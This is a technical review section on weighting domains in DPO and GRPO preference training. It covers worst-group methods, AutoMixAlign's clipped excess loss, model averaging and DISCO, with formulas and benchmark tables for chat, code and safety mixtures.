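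Even in mathematics, the correctness of the answers may contribute less to the contrast than it appears to. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on solutions to 3,500 problems. Preferring right answers to wrong ones raised its mathematics score from 71.1% to 73.0%, but the least effective combination of right and wrong answers still reached 71.9%. Even preferring wrong answers to right ones helped. Lee and colleagues credit the quality of the reasoning, though the gain from reversed labels could also mean that some of the benefit has little to do with the contrast. Widening the gap between the generators hardly improved mathematics further, but it did improve science and code, although every pair was about mathematics.

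### What to check in each domain

A developer who has counted the pairs in each domain still needs to know what they teach. The evidence above suggests checking, for every domain separately:

- how often the chosen response is longer, and by how much;
- the gap p_c − p_r for each formatting feature, keeping the sign so that opposite gaps don't cancel;
- which models wrote the chosen and rejected responses;
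- whether the chosen response is really better, by running the code, checking the answers or reading a sample;
- how the chosen responses compare with what the current model already writes;
- whether the two responses are so similar that training could lower the probability of both, which the CHES score helps to predict;
- how the generating models behave in situations the pairs don't cover, such as a user disputing a correct answer.

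A problem fixed in one domain can remain in others. *Olmo 3* found that chosen responses from the larger model tended to be longer, and limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. A length gap could remain in code and mathematics, and might have contributed to the puzzling fall in one code score when code prompts were added.

Developers can check only the features they think of, but the method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) can find others. It converts both responses in a pair to embeddings, subtracts one from the other, and trains a small network to describe each difference with about four of 32 possible features. A language model then names the features, and a regression that controls for length estimates how each one affects the chance that a response is chosen.

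Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven data sets and found conflicting preferences. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, which annotators of two other data sets disfavoured. In the Chatbot Arena data, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while annotators of a data set on harmlessness preferred refusals to unethical requests. A safety domain pooled from such sources could contain plenty of pairs, with some rewarding refusals and others penalising them. The study left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, so developers would have to test the method on those domains before relying on it there.

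## Can training adjust the balance between domains by itself?

Training can adjust the balance automatically by measuring each domain's loss at every step and giving more weight to the domains that lag behind. In the main DPO experiments on this idea, adaptive weighting raised all five benchmark scores for a mixture of three tasks, while sampling the tasks equally cut one coding score by 22 points. But another part of the method, which stops training on a pair once the model has learned it well enough, could also provide much of the benefit.

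Adjusting the balance automatically during training is appealing partly because developers who choose a mixture by hand, as Djuhera and colleagues did, may need many trial runs, and more whenever a data set changes.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replaced DPO's average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. They had groups of people in mind, such as the residents of different countries, but they note that the groups could also be subjects such as mathematics and physics. (They shorten the method's name to GRPO, which is also the name of the reinforcement learning method described earlier. Their name for the DPO version, GR-DPO, avoids the confusion.) The objective is

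$$\min_\theta \max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

where 𝓛_g is the average DPO loss on group g, and the weights α_g are non-negative and sum to one. The two forms are equal because the largest possible weighted average puts all its weight on the largest loss. The second form is more practical, since training can shift the weights gradually.

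Each step draws a pair at random from the pooled data. If the pair comes from group g and has loss ℓ, the algorithm then does the following:

1. Multiply α_g by exp(η_α · ℓ · N/N_g), where η_α is a step size, N is the total number of pairs and N_g is the number in the group.
2. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the pair, multiplied by α_g · N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g corrects for group size. With 1,000 code pairs and 100 safety pairs, safety comes up a tenth as often as code, but its factor is 11 and code's is 1.1. The two groups therefore count equally on average, and only a difference in their losses can make their weights differ.

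In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, repeated with 20 random seeds, simply weighting each pair by one over its group's size worked almost as well as GR-DPO when the groups differed only in size. GR-DPO did clearly better for the worse-off group when one group's preferences were also harder to learn.

Ramesh and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 2B on survey questions from five countries. The chosen response was a country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was another answer picked at random. They used IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. Over five seeds, group-robust training improved the worst group's loss and accuracy and made losses more even across groups. Groups 2 and 5 were the weakest. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had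 the most data, so a developer who looked for small groups would have missed it.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) found a much smaller benefit when it compared the same group weighting with ordinary DPO. It trained two models, of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on text about emotions, with six groups found by clustering. Over ten comparisons, the change in the worst group's accuracy at ranking pairs ranged from −0.5 to +1.3 points and averaged about +0.35.

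Concentrating on the worst group can also leave the others with too little weight. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested strict worst-task weighting in reinforcement learning. Nearly all the weight went to whichever task was worst at the time, and a number puzzle called Countdown received almost none after the early steps. The paper's method also considers how fast each task is improving. Combined with a sampler that keeps each task's share of the useful prompts at its target, the method raised worst-task accuracy by 16 to 28 points over ordinary GRPO. The 2024 paper suggests a simpler compromise, a fixed blend of average and worst-group loss, but developers would have to tune the blend.

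### Why raw loss is a poor guide

At the start of DPO every margin is zero, so every pair has a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69), and raw loss can't be used to tell which domains the model is weak in. The domains' losses separate later, but partly for reasons unrelated to which domain needs help. For example, long responses can build up large margins quickly, which lowers their loss.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem. Suppose a quarter of the labels in a chat domain are wrong. Even a model that learned the exact probabilities would have an average loss of −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or 0.56, on new chat pairs. If the model has reached a loss of 0.57 on chat and 0.45 on code, worst-group training will concentrate on chat, where there is almost nothing left to learn, even though the loss on code might be able to fall to 0.10.

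Excess loss is the model's loss on a task minus the loss of a specialist, a model trained on that task alone. If the model's losses are 0.57 on chat and 0.45 on code, and the specialists' losses are 0.56 and 0.10, the excess losses are 0.01 for chat and 0.35 for code. Code therefore gets more weight, even though chat has the higher loss.

Weighting groups by raw loss has caused problems outside DPO too. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) used SFT to train models to label messages between patients and clinicians. Standard worst-group weighting lowered the scores of three smaller Llama models by an average of 1.9 points on broad labels and 1.6 on detailed ones. The paper's own method adds weight only to groups that stay hard over many batches, and it never reduces the weight of an easy group. It raised both scores in all four Llama models tested. It doesn't use specialists,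 so smoothing out the noise in batch losses may partly replace them.

### How AutoMixAlign sets the weights

AutoMixAlign (AMA), the method of Corrado and colleagues, starts by training a specialist on each task with DPO and recording its loss on every pair in its data set. It then trains one general model on all the tasks, using the clipped excess loss

$$\mathcal{E}_i(\theta, z) = \max\{\mathcal{L}(\theta; z) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_i; z),\; 0\}$$

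where z is a pair from task i, θ_i stands for the specialist's parameters and 𝓛 is the standard DPO loss. (The paper's printed DPO loss leaves out the logarithms, presumably by mistake.) The objective is to minimise the largest task average:

$$\min_\theta \max_i \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{z \in D_i} \mathcal{E}_i(\theta, z)$$

The clipping applies to each pair separately. If two pairs have excess losses of +0.2 and −0.2, their plain average is zero, but their clipped average is 0.1. The model keeps training on the first pair but not on the second, unless that pair's loss rises back above the specialist's.

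There are two versions of the algorithm. The reweighting version, AMA-R, keeps a running weight q_i for each of k tasks, initially 1/k. At every step it does the following:

1. Set the training weights to α_i = (1 − c)q_i + c/k. The constant c is 0.1, so no task's weight can fall below a tenth of an equal share.
2. Draw a batch in which every task is equally likely.
3. Average the clipped excess loss over each task's pairs in the batch, multiply q_i by the exponential of that average, and rescale.
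4. Take a gradient step on the sum of the task averages, each multiplied by α_i.

Here is one weight update for two tasks, with invented losses and four pairs in the batch:

| Pair | Current loss | Specialist's loss | Clipped excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Chat 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Code 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Code 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 |

The averages are 0.20 for chat and 0.05 for code. Starting from 0.5 each, the running weights become 0.5 × e^0.20 = 0.611 and 0.5 × e^0.05 = 0.526, or 0.537 and 0.463 after rescaling to sum to 1. At the next step, chat's training weight is 0.9 × 0.537 + 0.05 = 0.534. These changes compound, so if the gap stayed the same for ten steps, chat's training weight would reach 0.79.

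The resampling version, AMA-S, uses α_i as the probability of drawing task i and weights every pair in the batch equally. It also divides each task's average by q_i before taking the exponential, so that a task it rarely draws can regain weight quickly. In the example, chat's probability would rise to 0.567.

*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), a paper on pretraining, explains that a larger sampling share increases both how much of a domain's data the model sees and how strongly the domain's errors affect each update, whereas a larger loss weight increases only the second.

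Corrado and colleagues built an artificial dataset from 10,000 safety pairs and ten copies of the same 250 code pairs, and treated each copy as a separate task. AMA-R drew safety pairs only one time in eleven, or about 1,136 times per epoch, and at most 90% of its model's responses were non-toxic. AMA-S learned to draw safety pairs more often, and close to 100% of its model's responses were non-toxic.

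AMA starts by prioritising the task that was easiest to fit. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, so the task whose specialist reached the lowest loss has the largest excess loss. Corrado and colleagues describe AMA as prioritising challenging tasks, which isn't quite true at this stage.

### Chat, code and safety together

All the experiments started from Zephyr 7B SFT, an open seven-billion-parameter model, and ran for up to three epochs. In the tables below, "pooled" means ordinary DPO on all the pairs together, and "equal sampling" means drawing each task with the same probability. Model averaging takes the mean of the specialists' parameters. MBPP and HumanEval scores are the percentages of programming problems solved within ten attempts.

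The first setup combined Chatbot Arena conversations with CodeUltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs about code.

| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | MBPP | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 35.3 | 8.6 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 36.1 |
| Chat specialist | 43.4 | 16.1 | 44.6 | 50.6 | 38.7 |
| Code specialist | 35.9 | 9.9 | 52.2 | 57.3 | 38.8 |
| Pooled | 39.7 | 15.2 | 37.8 | 47.8 | 35.1 |
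| Equal sampling | 42.5 | 11.2 | 36.3 | 51.8 | 35.5 |
| Model averaging | 42.1 | 11.5 | 48.6 | 55.5 | 39.4 |
| AMA-R | 42.5 | 18.2 | 51.4 | 54.9 | 41.8 |
| AMA-S | 43.4 | 15.6 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 40.2 |

Training on both data sets, whether by pooling or equal sampling, lowered the MBPP score by 12 to 14 points, to well below that of either specialist trained on one data set. Of the models trained on both, only the two AMA models lost nothing on any benchmark.

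The second setup combined UltraFeedback with PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences for harmless responses. Toxigen measures the percentage of responses that are not toxic.

| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Toxigen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 35.3 | 8.6 | 51.6 | 31.9 |
| General specialist | 42.5 | 17.6 | 36.1 | 32.1 |
| Safety specialist | 29.0 | 6.7 | 100.0 | 45.2 |
| Pooled | 41.2 | 6.9 | 100.0 | 49.4 |
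| Equal sampling | 44.2 | 15.5 | 99.9 | 53.2 |
| Model averaging | 39.4 | 12.2 | 100.0 | 50.5 |
| AMA-R | 44.6 | 16.2 | 99.7 | 53.5 |
| AMA-S | 44.6 | 16.9 | 100.0 | 53.8 |

Equal sampling looked like the safer choice in this setup. It came within a point of AMA on average, while pooling left the AlpacaEval 2 score lower than before DPO. The result was the opposite in the third setup, which added the safety data to the chat and code data.

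| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | MBPP | HumanEval | Toxigen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 35.3 | 8.6 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 39.2 |
| Pooled | 38.6 | 11.3 | 50.0 | 54.9 | 99.9 | 51.0 |
| Equal sampling | 47.5 | 11.8 | 27.7 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| Model averaging | 42.7 | 12.3 | 52.2 | 53.7 | 96.7 | 51.5 |
| AMA-R | 48.4 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 95.9 | 54.4 |
| AMA-S | 43.6 | 13.0 | 55.8 | 53.7 | 99.8 | 53.2 |

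Sampling equally from each domain can cause the regression it is meant to prevent. In one run, it lowered MBPP by 22 points and HumanEval by 13, even though a third of the sampled pairs were about code, while IFEval and Toxigen rose sharply. With ordinary pooling, both coding scores stayed at or above their starting values.

Both versions of AMA raised scores on every benchmark. The 9.42-point gain the paper highlights is for AMA-R over equal sampling in this setup, and the gain over pooling was 3.4 points.

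### Which part of the method helped?

AMA differs from equal sampling in two ways: it adapts the weights, and it stops training on pairs that the model has learned as well as the specialist did. Corrado and colleagues tested the two changes separately in the three-task setup. (Subtracting the specialist's loss without clipping doesn't change the gradient, so their "unclipped" version of AMA-S amounts to ordinary DPO with adaptive sampling.)

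| Sampling | Loss | MBPP | HumanEval | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Ordinary DPO | 27.7 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| Equal | Clipped excess | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| Adaptive | Ordinary DPO | 48.6 | 53.7 | 51.4 |
| Adaptive | Clipped excess | 55.8 | 53.7 | 53.2 |

Loss clipping alone recovered about 7 of the 8 points that separate equal sampling from AMA-S, and adaptive sampling alone recovered more than 6. Equal sampling did little harm once the loss was clipped, so the damage must have come from combining it with a loss that keeps updating the model on pairs it already ranks well.

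This looks like overfitting to the code pairs. Without clipping, AMA-S's loss on those pairs fell below the specialist's within half an epoch, and its MBPP score ended slightly lower than before DPO. Corrado and colleagues attribute that drop to overfitting. They don't explain the much larger drop under equal sampling, but it could have the same cause. If code was the smallest data set, equal sampling would have repeated its pairs most often.

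It is less certain how much adaptive weights add to clipping, because Corrado and colleagues evaluated only one model for each method and setup. Their ablations give a rough idea of the noise. When the weights are fixed at equal values, AMA-R and AMA-S become almost the same procedure, yet the two models scored 9.7 and 13.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.5 and 42.5 on IFEval. Their averages differed by 0.6 points. Adaptive weights raised the average by 1.8 points for AMA-R and 1.1 for AMA-S, which is more than 0.6 but not by a wide margin. The 22-point fall on MBPP is much larger than any of these differences.

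Corrado and colleagues also trained with the weights fixed at their average values from an adaptive run. With AMA-R, this gave an average score of 54.1, almost as good as the 54.4 from adapting the weights throughout training. With AMA-S, it gave 50.7, which was worse than equal weights. Repeating each run once would show whether this contrast is real.

### Model averaging and the cost of specialists

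Each preference pair belongs to one specialist's data set, so training all the specialists takes as many updates as one pooled run of the same number of epochs. Training the general model takes the same number again. AMA therefore takes about twice as much compute as ordinary DPO, regardless of the number of tasks. The specialists can train in parallel, and because their losses are stored with the data, they don't take up memory while the general model trains.

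For the same money as AMA-R, a developer could do one pooled run and one run with equal sampling, and keep the better model. That model would have averaged 35.5, 53.2 and 51.0 in the three setups, compared with 41.8, 53.5 and 54.4 for AMA-R. On this comparison, AMA-R was worth the money in the first and third setups.

Model averaging needs only the specialists, so it takes half as much compute as AMA. In the three-task setup, it also raised scores on all five benchmarks, and its average was slightly higher than pooling's. Developers can try different proportions without retraining. With chat and code weighted three to one, the averaged model scored 40.4 in the first setup, just above AMA-S, but its MBPP score was 48.2, slightly lower than before DPO.

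The right proportions can be hard to find. In the second setup, increasing the general specialist's share from half to three quarters raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.2 to 15.7 but lowered the Toxigen score from 100.0 to 78.2. Neither proportion came close to AMA on both benchmarks.

### Limits of the evidence

All of AMA's results come from one 7B model and at most three real tasks. Each task was a whole public data set, so the domain labels were already known. In an artificial test with eleven tasks, splitting the same code data into ten "tasks" was enough to leave safety with too little influence on training under AMA-R, which shows how much these labels can matter. Jian and Yang's clustering needs no labels, but their groups gained little.

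Excess loss doesn't remove all the noise from bad labels. The specialists trained for three epochs on the same pairs later used to record their losses, so they may have memorised some wrong labels. The general model would then have to memorise those labels too before its excess loss reached zero. Measuring the specialists on held-out pairs would help show how often this happens.

AMA also can't protect a task that has no preference pairs, because it has no loss to measure there. It would not have detected the routing task's 30-point drop in Yuan's experiment. And weighting whole domains doesn't control which labels appear on the rejected side within each domain, which was the suspected problem in the dialogue study.

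Even when a domain has evaluation pairs, a model can rank them correctly and still perform poorly. Corrado and colleagues saved a checkpoint every half epoch and chose the one that ranked evaluation pairs most accurately. If they also chose the equal-sampling model this way, the method selected a checkpoint whose coding scores had collapsed.

The theoretical guarantees don't fully cover the method as used. For convex losses, which large language models don't have, the error in the worst task's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. The proof for AMA-S also applies to ordinary losses of at most 1, averaged over all training steps, rather than to the final model's clipped excess loss. It assumes that half of the sampling probability is always spread equally over the tasks, but the experiments spread only a tenth this way.

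### When three quarters of the prompts come from one domain

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied the domain shares directly in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, but used reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on 4,000 prompts per run with GRPO, which compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. The balanced run took a quarter of its prompts from each of four domains, while each of the other runs took 75% from one domain and about 8% from each of the rest. The domains included IMDB (film reviews to classify), Natural Questions (factual questions) and ARC (school science questions).

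| Training prompts | IMDB | GSM8K | MATH | Natural Questions | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89.6 | 57.9 | 23.8 | 14.9 | 47.4 |
| 75% mathematics | 87.8 | 59.0 | 24.4 | 14.0 | 46.0 |
| 75% IMDB | 90.9 | 56.9 | 23.5 | 13.9 | 45.9 |
| 75% Natural Questions | 89.4 | 56.2 | 23.4 | 16.6 | 46.6 |
| 75% ARC | 88.8 | 55.3 | 22.5 | 14.2 | 48.3 |

Scores on each benchmark were highest when its own domain dominated, and scores in the other domains were always lower than in the balanced run. The pattern is much clearer than in the DPO mixtures of *Olmo 3*, but the effects are small. Cutting a domain's share from 25% to about 8% never lowered its score by more than 2.7 points. These differences are relative to the balanced run, not to the model before training.

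Zhou and colleagues propose DISCO, which multiplies each reward by two weights. For a domain with share p of the prompts, the domain weight is log(1 + 1/p), which is 0.85 at a share of 75% and about 2.6 at 8.3%, or three times as much. They also tried 1/p, which would make that ratio nine, but the logarithmic weight gave better averages on all three models they compared. The difficulty weight is roughly one over the fraction of the model's answers that were right, so a prompt with one right answer in four gets three times the weight of a prompt with three in four.

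The domain weight did little by itself. These are average scores over the five benchmarks and the four unbalanced mixtures:

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Domain weight only | Difficulty weight only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.2 | 45.9 | 46.1 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 65.0 | 65.0 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.3 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 27.9 |

DISCO with both weights had the best average on five of the six models in the wider comparison, with a gain of 4.4 points on Qwen3 0.6B. Some of the improvement may come from dropping a step that standardises the rewards, which DISCO also does. Dr. GRPO, an existing variant that drops this step and one other but has no domain weights, reached 47.1 on the smallest model in the table.

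The effect of frequency should carry over to DPO, where a common domain also contributes more of the updates. The domain weight would be easy to copy because it depends only on each domain's share of the data. The difficulty weight would be harder to copy because DPO doesn't generate new answers during training. Excess loss is probably the nearest equivalent.

A small domain may be riskier in DPO than in GRPO. In GRPO, a prompt stops affecting the model once all its sampled answers are right. In ordinary DPO, a pair's effect never quite reaches zero, so drawing the same few pairs repeatedly could do more harm. AMA's clipping gives DPO a similar stopping point.
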